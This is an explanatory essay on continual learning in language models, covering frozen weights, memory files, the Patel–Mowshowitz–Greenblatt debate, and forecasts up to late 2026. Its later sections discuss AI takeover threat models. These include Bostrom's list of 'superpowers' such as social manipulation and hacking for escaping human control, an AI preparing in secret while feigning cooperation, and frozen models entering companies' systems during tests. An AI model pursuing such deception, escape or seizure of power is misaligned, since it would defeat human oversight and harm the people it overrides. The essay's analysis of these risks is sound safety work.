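# Learning on the job and whether AI systems need it to gain real-world power

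## Frozen weights and what it would mean to learn on the job

Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving from experience while it is in use, without losing what it could already do. People do this routinely. A new employee arrives with a general education and becomes useful over weeks and months by learning how a particular office, its customers and its machines work. Most current AI systems do this only in a limited way. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire nearly all their abilities before release, after which their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, stay fixed. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether a system that cannot learn from its own work could hold down a job, transform an economy or, in the worst case, take control away from people.

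### From training to deployment

A language model is a program that continues text. Inside it is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections each carry a number, the weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from a news site about AI, recounts, the weights start out random. Training then repeats one small operation. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word; the training software measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. With θ for all the weights together, L(θ) for the error and η for a small step size, one step is

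θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Developers run this step an enormous number of times over a huge body of text. They then continue with smaller, chosen sets of data and with human ratings of the model's answers, so that it behaves acceptably. No fact ends up in a single identifiable place. What the model can do lies spread across billions of weights.

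After that, the developer freezes the weights and deploys the model to do work for users or for the developer itself. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tells its customers that the weights stay fixed for any given model identifier. The software around them, such as the request router and the safety filters, can change, and this occasionally shifts the model's behaviour slightly. Praise or correction from a user does not change the weights. Transformer describes this as a protection, because if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably erode its original training.

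A deployed model can still adapt to the text in its input. If that text includes a few worked examples of a new task, the model will often perform the task without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. The maximum size of the input is called the context window. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and two million tokens is about 25 novels' worth of text.

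This adaptation lasts only while the model is given the text. By default, Anthropic's programming interface is stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing between replies, so a customer's software must resend the whole conversation with every request. The earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude. If no software resends the history after a session ends, the model loses the user's corrections, the approaches it had ruled out, and whatever it had worked out about what this user means by "soon". The transcript may remain on a server, and the developer may train a later model on it, but that would be a new round of training, done away from the job.

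*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) also describes models as normally "trained once and frozen", but reports an exception, a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them itself and improved. It is far more common to leave the weights unchanged and store what the model needs to remember in the harness, the software around a model that runs its actions and keeps its memories, notes and tools. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, Claude can create, update and delete files that persist between sessions, and read them when they become relevant. Transformer likens this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. People disagree about whether the comparison is fair to a well-kept set of notes.

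### One formula for both kinds of change

Changing the weights and keeping notes look like very different things, but one formula covers both. It comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by a group that publishes as the CLE Team:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts updates and θ is the weights, as before. The stored state, s, is whatever the learner retains outside its weights: memories, written procedures, records of past cases. Experience, e, is the material available to learn from, which may be a single user's remark or a bundle of many interactions with their results and rewards. U is the update rule. It takes the old weights, the old state and the new experience, and returns new weights and a new state. The gradient step above is one way of computing the θ part of U. For an agent with frozen weights the formula shrinks to

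Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

so θ comes out as it went in, and anything the agent learns has to go into s.

Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI assistant to draft its invoices. One client wants any bill above £10,000 split into separate parts, one for each phase of the project. The bookkeeper knows this, but nobody has written it down. In its first week the assistant drafts a single invoice for £14,000, the client sends it back, and the bookkeeper tells the assistant to split it. The draft, the rejection and the correction make up e₀. For the rest of that session the assistant gets such invoices right, because the correction is still in its context.

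Whether the assistant repeats its mistake next week depends on U. If the harness keeps nothing, U returns (θ₀, s₀) and the assistant makes the same mistake again. If the harness keeps a memory file, s₁ is s₀ plus a line such as "split this client's invoices above £10,000 by phase". The harness puts that line into the context when the next session opens, and the assistant gets the invoice right with the same weights, θ₀. The developer could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of data, here the firm's corrected invoices. U then returns new weights θ₁, and the assistant splits the invoice without a note in its context.

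The rule exists because each of the client's project managers can approve only £10,000. An experienced bookkeeper would probably guess this, and would know what to do when the client raises the limit or a similar client objects to a large bill. The current note covers neither case. A note that included the reason would cover both, and so would weights trained on that fuller lesson. Arguments about continual learning often confuse how good a lesson is with where the system stores it.

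There is a further trap. The split invoice also persists, in the firm's accounting system, and the assistant can look it up next month. *Continual Learning Exam* assigns records of this kind to the environment and only what the harness itself retains to s. A lasting record lets work carry on from where it stopped. It does not show that the agent has become any better at the work, and for that one has to follow a sequence of tasks and see whether earlier experience improves later results. (On the CLE Team's own sequence of professional assignments, the best frozen-weight system completed 47.7% of the levels.)

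### Where a lasting change can sit

An agent built on a language model has five parts that can change for good while it is in use.

| Place | What changes | In the invoicing case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training set | The developer fine-tunes the model on corrected invoices |
| Context window | The text the model has in view | The harness carries one very long conversation forward and never clears it |
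| Memory bank | Notes or records that the harness fetches when they are relevant | A line about the client in a memory file |
| Harness program | The code that decides when the model plans, acts and checks | A new step compares each draft with the client's last five invoices |
| Tools | The functions the model can call | A small script splits a bill by project phase |

Only the weights belong to θ. The other four fall under s if one reads it broadly, although the CLE Team held the harness's code fixed in their experiments and let only its contents vary. One system can use all five at once. How long a change must last depends on the project. A context that survives three months lasts long enough for a three-month project, even if the harness deletes it afterwards. A person can also make any of these changes by hand, but then the system improves only as fast as somebody finds time to read its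 transcripts and write down the lessons.

Continual learning is lasting change in any of these places, during deployment, that improves later performance without destroying earlier abilities. "Learning on the job" is more demanding, because it means learning continually in a particular workplace as humans do, quickly and from few examples. Three more terms describe what makes that hard.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or per piece of feedback. A competent bookkeeper can learn from one rejected invoice, whereas a fine-tuning run might need hundreds of variations on it to change a model's behaviour reliably.

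Feedback is sparse when signals of success or failure are rare, late or vague. The returned invoice was an unusually clear signal. More often a client pays six weeks late, and the cause could be the invoice's format, the amount or someone's holiday. The learner then has to work out which of its actions, if any, caused the result. On a year-long project, the only feedback may come at the end.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them. The same weights serve many abilities, so a change that improves how a model processes invoices can damage its handling of tax codes. Researchers described the effect in small networks in 1989, and Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. People also lose skills, but gradually. The usual explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and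 in fairly separate patterns, while the neocortex changes slowly. In 2016 and 2017 machine-learning researchers tried several remedies, including replaying old examples alongside new ones and limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Adding a line to a memory file cannot cause this damage because it leaves the weights alone, but a wrong note will mislead the assistant on every invoice it applies to until someone finds it.

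Systems also differ in how much of their learning they direct themselves. The CLE Team sort them into five tiers. In the first, the agent follows a developer's rules about what to record and when. In the second, it makes those decisions itself within a familiar family of tasks, and in the third, it can do so in unfamiliar fields without a new procedure from its designers. In the fourth, it designs investigations into a research problem that somebody else has set, and in the fifth, it also chooses the problems. The team place products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork in the first tier, with signs of the second. A bookkeeper who moves from the engineering firm to a hospital and picks up its habits within a month would be at about the third.

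### Learning and Bostrom's "superpowers"

Worries about AI taking over are older than language models, and the best-known list of what a takeover would require makes no mention of learning on the job. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace summarised the list in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes for an online reading group on the book. Bostrom names six "superpowers" that might matter especially to an AI that wanted to control the world:

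- intelligence amplification, for raising its own intelligence;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape;
- technology research, for military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest.

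Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. His scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over that work, and its intelligence rises rapidly. Next, it prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate. Finally, it acts openly.

Bostrom's list has no entry for finding out how a particular institution works, yet most of its entries depend on it. A system has to know something about a guard to talk him into opening a door. Breaking into a company is easier if the system knows who approves what and which alarms the staff ignore, and earning money inside a firm soon requires knowing rules like the one about £10,000 invoices. Much of this isn't in any book, and people tell some of it only to colleagues they have come to trust.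 The list describes skills at full strength and doesn't explain how a system learns the local facts it needs to use them. Bostrom left this open because he expected that a human-level AI would probably have learning as a central feature, according to Grace's notes on an earlier chapter, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, so he wasn't imagining an AI that wrote brilliant code but remembered nothing from the day before.

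Intelligence amplification is different from learning on the job. *Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes gathering knowledge about tasks from recursive self-improvement, which means lasting changes that make later improvements easier. In the formula, learning the invoicing rule changes s or θ, while recursive self-improvement changes U. A system could be excellent at designing learning algorithms and know nothing about the firm, or the reverse.

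Bostrom thought that a few strong skills could produce the others, so that an AI good enough at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. On that view, such an AI could also fix its own weakness at learning on the job. This works only if that weakness doesn't hold back its research, which it might, since people get better at AI research with practice. A reader in Grace's group objected more broadly that intelligence alone does not bring extreme power, and that a superintelligent AI would have such power only after acquiring knowledge and skills as people do.

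### Three claims that often run together

Writers have claimed that AI "needs" to learn on the job for at least three different purposes, and such learning could be necessary for one purpose but not another.

One claim is that without learning on the job, an AI system cannot replace a typical worker, however well it does on isolated tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the lack of continual learning central to *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and called it a "huge huge problem". The natural test is to compare an AI system with an employee after six months in the same job, because a comparison on the first morning would not show the effect of learning.

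The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the larger claim that AI must learn on the job before it can have a transformative economic impact, on the scale of the industrial revolution. In a remark quoted by Transformer, he holds that language models stuck at roughly their current level, with no continual learning, would still have a transformational impact. This is compatible with Patel's view that they make poor employees. Firms can reorganise work around what frozen models do well, and can write down the rules that the bookkeeper used to remember. A model that proves theorems or finds flaws in software may not need to know how any particular office works.

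Neither of these implies the claim about takeover, that AI systems could not gain decisive control over human affairs without learning on the job. An AI might be a mediocre bookkeeper and still break into computer networks, and a takeover that relied mainly on hacking might require little of the knowledge that makes a good colleague. Conversely, frozen models could transform an economy while people remained firmly in charge, because holding power against opponents who study and adapt to an AI seems to require the AI to adapt in return, perhaps for years.

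Whichever claim is at issue, "needs" is ambiguous in a second way, because the learning needed could be lasting change of any kind (including notes), change at human speed from a handful of examples, or change to the weights. If a takeover would require an AI to build up knowledge over many months, then s must change, but it already does in agents with memory files. To conclude that present systems could not take over because they cannot learn, one would have to show that a takeover requires the kind of learning they lack.

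## The argument that learning on the job is the main bottleneck

Dwarkesh Patel did much to popularize the claim that AI cannot replace a typical worker until it learns on the job. He interviews AI researchers, some of whom told him that AGI was two years away, and in June 2025 he explained why he expected it to take longer. Several of them replied in detail. By November 2026 he had changed his mind about the timing, though he still thought that today's models lack basic learning abilities.

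### Patel's case

Patel began with his own experience of spending over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. The tools were meant to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose and pick out clips worth posting. He also tried writing essays with a model, passage by passage. These tasks should suit a language model well because they are short, self-contained, and begin and end in text. He rated the models five out of ten, which impressed him, but it bothered him that they never improved beyond that.

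Patel thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise. A person who starts at five out of ten on a task improves. His editors became very good by noticing what his audience liked and what excited him. A model may start out better than the average person at a task, but its user has no way of giving it high-level feedback and is stuck with the abilities it shipped with. Rewording the prompt helps a little, but in his experience it never produced anything close to an employee's improvement.

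He illustrates this with a saxophone lesson in which each student stands for a new session with a model and the teacher's notes stand for the prompt. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. This student also fails, so the teacher improves the notes for a third. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

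This example involves two difficulties. Text may be unable to convey the skill, and no student gets a second attempt. An instrument is an extreme case of the first difficulty, since so much of playing depends on the lips and fingers. Patel's experience of writing essays with a model is closer to office work, and there the second difficulty caused most of the problems. The model's suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs. After he rewrote them and showed it his versions, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost everything it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries of long sessions did not solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

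Zvi Mowshowitz's point-by-point reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, attributes several of these problems to poor technique. If four paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, he argues, a user could start every session with a file of such paragraphs. A comment in the code could explain why an improvement must stay. In the saxophone example, the user can give the student up to millions of tokens of notes, let her build tools, and send the same student back in the same state of mind as often as he likes. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly. He may be right, but the skill would then be in the robot's program, and someone would have had to do the programming, whereas Patel's editors needed no such project.

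Mowshowitz answers that people overlook how much investment it takes to train human workers. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and in many jobs an employee makes no profit for the firm for years. Few companies have invested that much in an AI worker, which is sensible because a better model will soon be available. The investment would become worthwhile if progress stalled.

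Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel replied in his essay that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many subtasks passably but firms could not use them as actual employees. The figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. One critic, Matt Reardon, accused Patel of overrating the difficulty of work he knows well, and Mowshowitz added that most white-collar hours go to work far less bespoke than Patel's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed much else in the essay but also doubted that massive white-collar automation would come without further AI progress.

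The same argument made Patel expect enormous change later on. People learn separately, and most of what an employee knows leaves with her. Copies of a model could pool what they learn. If N copies are at work, the update rule from the previous section can take in the experience of all of them at once:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ¹, eₙ², …, eₙᴺ)

Copies of an AI could share what they learn on the job. If a copy at an engineering firm learned that a client's managers have approval limits, a copy at a hospital could ask about such limits the next day. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost everything, without further advances in its algorithms.

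### A gap of degree

Patel considered reinforcement learning as a remedy. In this method, a model attempts a task many times and the training software strengthens whatever led to a good score. A clever enough model might turn a user's remark into a set of practice problems with automatic scoring and train on them. Patel thought this sounded "really hard" and doubted it would carry over from one kind of task to another, whereas his editors had not needed a specially designed exercise for each part of their work.

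In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Greenblatt argues that people may be doing much the same thing without the exercises. A worker sees for herself or hears from a colleague that something went well or badly, and her brain adjusts. An AI could apply reinforcement learning to the same signals. At present it would learn less than she does because it is less sample-efficient and worse at self-verification, the ability to judge one's own work correctly even when training pushes towards whatever the judge approves. An assistant that wrongly approves its own invoices and then trains on those approvals becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. Greenblatt thinks both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking, although AI companies had published little evidence about sample efficiency when he wrote.

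If he is right, Patel was wrong to look for a missing mechanism, because ordinary progress might close the gap, though that could take a long time. A system that needs a thousand times as many examples as a bookkeeper differs from her only in degree, but no firm would use it for work that required learning from rejected invoices.

Greenblatt also doubted that learning was usually what held models back. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcasting tasks, but that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use feature. In software engineering, models in mid-2025 fell short of what a person could do in three hours, typically because they were poor agents or got confused. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, lists which limitations of current agents effective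 continual learning would fix as an underexplored question.

Events since then support Greenblatt on software. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% by August. Claude's weights are fixed at release, so most of that rise must come from new models and better software around them. The figures do not show what holds Claude back in the rest of the work, where a lack of experience may matter more.

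Greenblatt's most striking argument is a piece of arithmetic. He puts the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and in 2025 he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. Dividing one by the other gives

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

so one training run would contain as much computation as about 3,300 human lifetimes. Suppose a company found an algorithm that learned as much from each example as the best human learners, with about as much computation as a brain uses. It could give a single system thousands of lifetimes of learning almost at once, and Greenblatt thinks the result would be vastly superhuman. On these numbers there is no long period in which AI learns like a good employee and is otherwise unremarkable. Either sample efficiency stays below the human level, or AI systems reach that level only by spending far more computation on each example.

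The lifetime figure is a rough estimate, but the conclusion holds even if the brain does ten times as much computation, because the run would still use as much as 330 lifetimes. Greenblatt himself expects AI companies to make up for poor sample efficiency by using large amounts of data and computation, and by training a skill once for use in many copies. He therefore expects them to automate AI research fully before any system matches the best human learners. His arithmetic also bears on Patel's picture of pooled copies, since the pooled system would improve more slowly than Patel imagined if learning efficiently from each example takes a great deal of computation.

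### Baking skills in before release

Patel returned to the subject six months later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By then, a supply chain of companies was selling AI developers training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as finding things in a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel calls this kind of training "pre-baking" skills, and he thought it revealed what AI companies really expected. He argued that the environments are pointless if models will soon teach themselves on the job. If they won't, AGI is not imminent, since people can start work without first rehearsing every program they might ever use.

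Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, supported his view. Millidge compared developers paying doctors and other experts billions for worked examples to the building of earlier expert systems, when developers paid experts to turn their thinking into code. He had lengthened his own forecasts somewhat because of this comparison.

At a dinner Patel attended, a biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought that might be true, but that it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for every small task in one laboratory, including one for the way it prepares its slides. Human labour is valuable, he argues, because people can learn such tasks without one. He makes a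 similar point about robots. With a little practice, people can do useful work by steering today's robots remotely, so he thinks the hardware is good enough and the robots lack the ability to learn as people do.

The dilemma about training environments is weaker than it looks. A developer may build in a skill because teaching it once is cheaper than having every copy learn it again at every customer. Patel concedes this for browsers and other common tools, but replies that most jobs need a great deal of knowledge specific to one company. A reader commenting on the December essay suggested that practice in enough varied environments might also teach a model to adapt to new ones, much as training on a huge body of text gave models a common-sense understanding of the world. If so, models with more such practice should pick up unfamiliar work faster, which can be tested. By September 2026, Millidge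 was reporting that reinforcement learning generalised to some extent in practice.

Patel also considered a rival explanation for AI's modest economic effect at the time, that firms take years to adopt anything new. His answer, borrowed from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, was that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately. Firms hire people all the time, and an AI employee could read the company's entire message history in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. That gap is decent evidence that the models of 2025 lacked something employers pay for, but much weaker evidence that they lacked continual learning in particular, because unreliable or confused agents would have produced the same gap.

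The reply that has held up best is that developers might train in advance only the skills of an AI researcher, then leave a million copies to discover how to learn from experience. Patel mocked this idea in December 2025, comparing it to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He asked how a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century.

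Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, had given an answer that summer. He thought that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about when AI systems would learn flexibly on the job. Patel gave even odds of this happening by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo argued that once AI systems program better than any human, research on algorithms will speed up, and inventions that seem to belong to 2032 will arrive years early. In the scenario, developers retrain their models on data that includes real work, first every week and then every day, until a more elegant method replaces this partway through. The automated researchers need to run and interpret experiments fast enough to shorten the remaining five to fifteen years of work to between one and three, according to a rough estimate in a comment on the December essay. They can do this without learning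 as children do.

That comment also treats all the copies of an AI together as one learner. Suppose an AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job. Ten thousand copies gather ten thousand weeks of experience in a week, which teaches them as much as ten weeks would teach a person. Together they learn the job ten times faster than a human would, although each copy learns very slowly. This works only for jobs that thousands of copies can attempt at once, and the comment gives war as an exception, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Patel gave other examples on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026: building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. No data centre can recreate these, and the result of each attempt may take months or years to arrive.

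### Long contexts and a large world

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is needed at all. Transformer reports that he was more optimistic than Patel by August 2025, and in February 2026 he argued that broad training and long contexts may together be enough. In the invoicing case, training would supply general bookkeeping knowledge, and the context would hold this firm's contracts, messages and old invoices. The assistant would read in a few minutes what a new employee picks up over months. Greenblatt had likewise thought it very plausible that better continual learning would grow out of in-context learning. The proposal looks strongest where a workplace writes things down, and weaker where knowledge exists only in people's habits or the work produces more relevant material than the context can hold.

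Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks no amount of preparation is enough. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by Sequoia Capital, he and his former student defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it go out of date and need constant updating. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He is much more optimistic than Patel about the remedy, and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a training method called continual backprop.

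Two other prominent researchers came closer to Patel's position in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. In an interview a month later, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning. He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". The interview also covered his company's plan for a model that learns from deployment.

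Amodei and Sutton disagree partly about how much of a job is specific to one workplace and how fast that part changes, which could be measured. The answer surely varies by job, since a tax adviser's rules are mostly in print, while a hospital ward's habits mostly aren't. Neither man is neutral. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells models with fixed weights, and Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

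### Gradual progress and the leader's advantage

Patel argued in December 2025 that the first company to achieve continual learning was unlikely to win everything, even if pooled learning could produce a superintelligence. He thought continual learning would arrive gradually, as in-context learning had, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. He expected them to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but thought reaching the human level would take another five to ten years. Rivals could try each early version, work out how it was done and copy it.

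He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their clients and the next thousand would learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would learn much that was new. The benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies, N. If the error rate fell in proportion to N^(−0.3), for example, ten times as many copies would halve it, since 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5. Going from a thousand copies to ten thousand might bring the rate from 8% to 4%, and the next tenfold increase would bring it only to 2%. Although the absolute gain shrinks each time, a company with ten times its rival's customers would still have half the error rate. That is a considerable advantage in most markets, so a power law alone does not rule out a dominant leader.

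Patel's other reason was that earlier advantages people had expected to compound, such as having the most chat users, had done little to reduce competition. He later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was because data drives most of the progress, and a competitor can collect good data by querying a leading model through its public interface. That would explain why the best open models were, by the research group Epoch AI's estimate, only four months behind the closed ones.

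In August 2026 Patel took a different view of the leader's position. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* predicts that the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training, because the best model attracts the most demanding work and the most useful feedback. The two positions can be reconciled if competitors can easily copy the way a model learns from its customers but can't get the lessons themselves. Patel grants that merging lessons from many customers into one model may be technically harder than updating a separate model for each, and so far his strongest claims about pooled learning rest on the expectation that somebody will solve this.

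### The forecasts in December 2026

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test for the second forecast was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and his audience as deeply as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to get there, but seven years seemed to him a long time, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

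Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against him on both. He pointed out that tax work breaks down into small steps that somebody can check, and that human accountants don't set a very high standard, since a prestigious firm once forgot to include his city tax.

Neither date has come, and the reports from Patel's office are mixed. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a conversation he hosted in September, comes with an advertisement that describes an AI agent working on his interviews. The agent uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits, then sends him its best clips. Picking clips was one of the tasks he had rated at five out of ten. An advertisement is weak evidence, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 24 November, Patel said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open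 questions in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He still held that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities.

His view of how the weakness will end has changed completely. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In his essay of 13 November he expects AI systems to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to at least match the top experts in every field by 2030. That is two years before his old date for learning on the job, and an AI could hardly match the best video editors without learning on the job as they do. He has in effect accepted the argument about automated research that he called super implausible eleven months earlier.

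AI's success in mathematics did much to persuade him. An AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, although he concedes that current systems show little ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks AI research suits these systems even better, because developers care whether a method makes training measurably more efficient and hardly care about the theory. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI.

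Whether this will produce learning on the job depends on what kind of discovery is missing. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas believes that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining ideas already in circulation. If human-like learning is a similar combination, persistent AI researchers are well placed to find it, provided they can measure their progress. Patel suggests measuring how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the work lies in defining a measure that systems can't cheat on. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, raised the deeper worry in the September conversation that current methods may be far from the best learner that could run on a chip. If so, today's systems might be unable to invent what replaces them.

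Millidge and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, took part in the same conversation. Patel asked them what technical reasons might keep the world of 2036 from being full of superintelligences. Millidge's default answer was that models never learn to generalise well and nobody solves continual learning, which he thought unlikely. Schulman agreed, and described a cycle in which each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after a month or so. 张 writes in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the three guests expect the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, and that they would call continual learning solved only at that stage.

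Kokotajlo has become more confident since 2025. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he debated Ege Erdil, who expects a much slower transition. Only the 2025 forecasts in this table include a date for learning on the job itself.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
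| Schulman | September 2026 | AI surpasses top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in perhaps three to four years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least equals the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% chance before 2029 of AI more competent than any human expert; expects superintelligence in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same before 2029; full automation around 2040 |

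Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives the shortest timescale that includes a number. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He expects such a system to be good at learning from real-world experience. He does not think it would need a long period of learning on the job first, because even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

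## Whether a takeover would require learning on the job

Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. Anyone who believes that power takes practice in the real world will doubt this, and will find support in what Patel and others have said about jobs, companies and research. Few of them were discussing takeover, so the argument has to be a reconstruction. It has four premises:

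1. To gain and keep power, an AI system must act inside particular governments, companies and armies, and much of how these work is missing from its training data.
2. The people who oppose it change what they do, so its knowledge goes out of date.
3. Feedback is rare and late, and many steps allow only one attempt.
4. A system with frozen weights cannot gain the skill it needs under those conditions.

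If all four are true, a system must be able to learn on the job to take over, so one whose weights stay frozen cannot. A weaker conclusion is that a takeover is possible without such learning but would be slower or more likely to fail. If learning on the job were required, a government could rule out a takeover by making sure that no AI system could do it. If it only helps, the same check would show that the risk is lower, but not how much lower. Mowshowitz thinks learning on the job would speed up economic change but isn't required for it, since he expects firms to build around whatever frozen models can do.

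### Whether power runs through institutions

Patel comes closest to the premise about institutions in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He asks what training environment could teach an AI to match Lyndon Johnson as a politician or Elon Musk as the founder of a rocket company. He argues that no data centre can recreate elections or court cases, and such skills belong in the same category. He is writing about ability in politics and business, but this bears closely on takeover, since winning a Senate seat is one way to gain power.

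Steven Byrnes argues that an AI would not need to understand institutions or work through them to take over. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and then build its own economy. It would need computer chips, and he expects there to be enough of them already to run hundreds of millions of AIs that think as well and as fast as people. He is describing a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and he considers language models a lesser problem.

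Language models also have routes to power that largely avoid institutions, such as hacking. Thousands of organisations run the same software, so knowledge of a flaw can be used against many of them, and an attacker often learns within seconds whether an attack has worked. Research is similar when a computer can run the experiments. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that their own frozen-weight models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Once inside, a model can read an organisation's messages and manuals to obtain facts missing from its training data.

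Governing a country takes much more than breaking into a system. An AI that shut down a power grid would still need people to repair it, and would have to know how to make them do it. The premise about institutions is weak if the AI kills people or replaces them with machines, but much stronger if it leaves them in place and rules through their existing organisations.

### Opponents who adapt and steps that allow one attempt

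Patel notes that politics, business and trading are "reset-free non-stationary environments", which are an open problem in reinforcement learning. "Reset-free" means the learner can't start over, and "non-stationary" means the world changes while it learns. Of his examples, trading is the closest to a fight, because other traders respond to any strategy that makes money. He doesn't discuss people resisting an AI, but they would surely adapt too, by repairing the flaws it had used, no longer trusting its messages and switching machines off.

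Frozen weights are a handicap in such a contest because every copy has the same blind spots. Someone who finds a trick that fools one copy can use it on the others until the developer, or the AI itself, finds a way to correct them. A model can still change its tactics through in-context learning, and large organisations often need months to respond to something new, so a takeover that lasted a few days would be over before most of its opponents had adapted. The handicap would matter more if the AI had to hold power for ten years, because its opponents would have plenty of time to study it.

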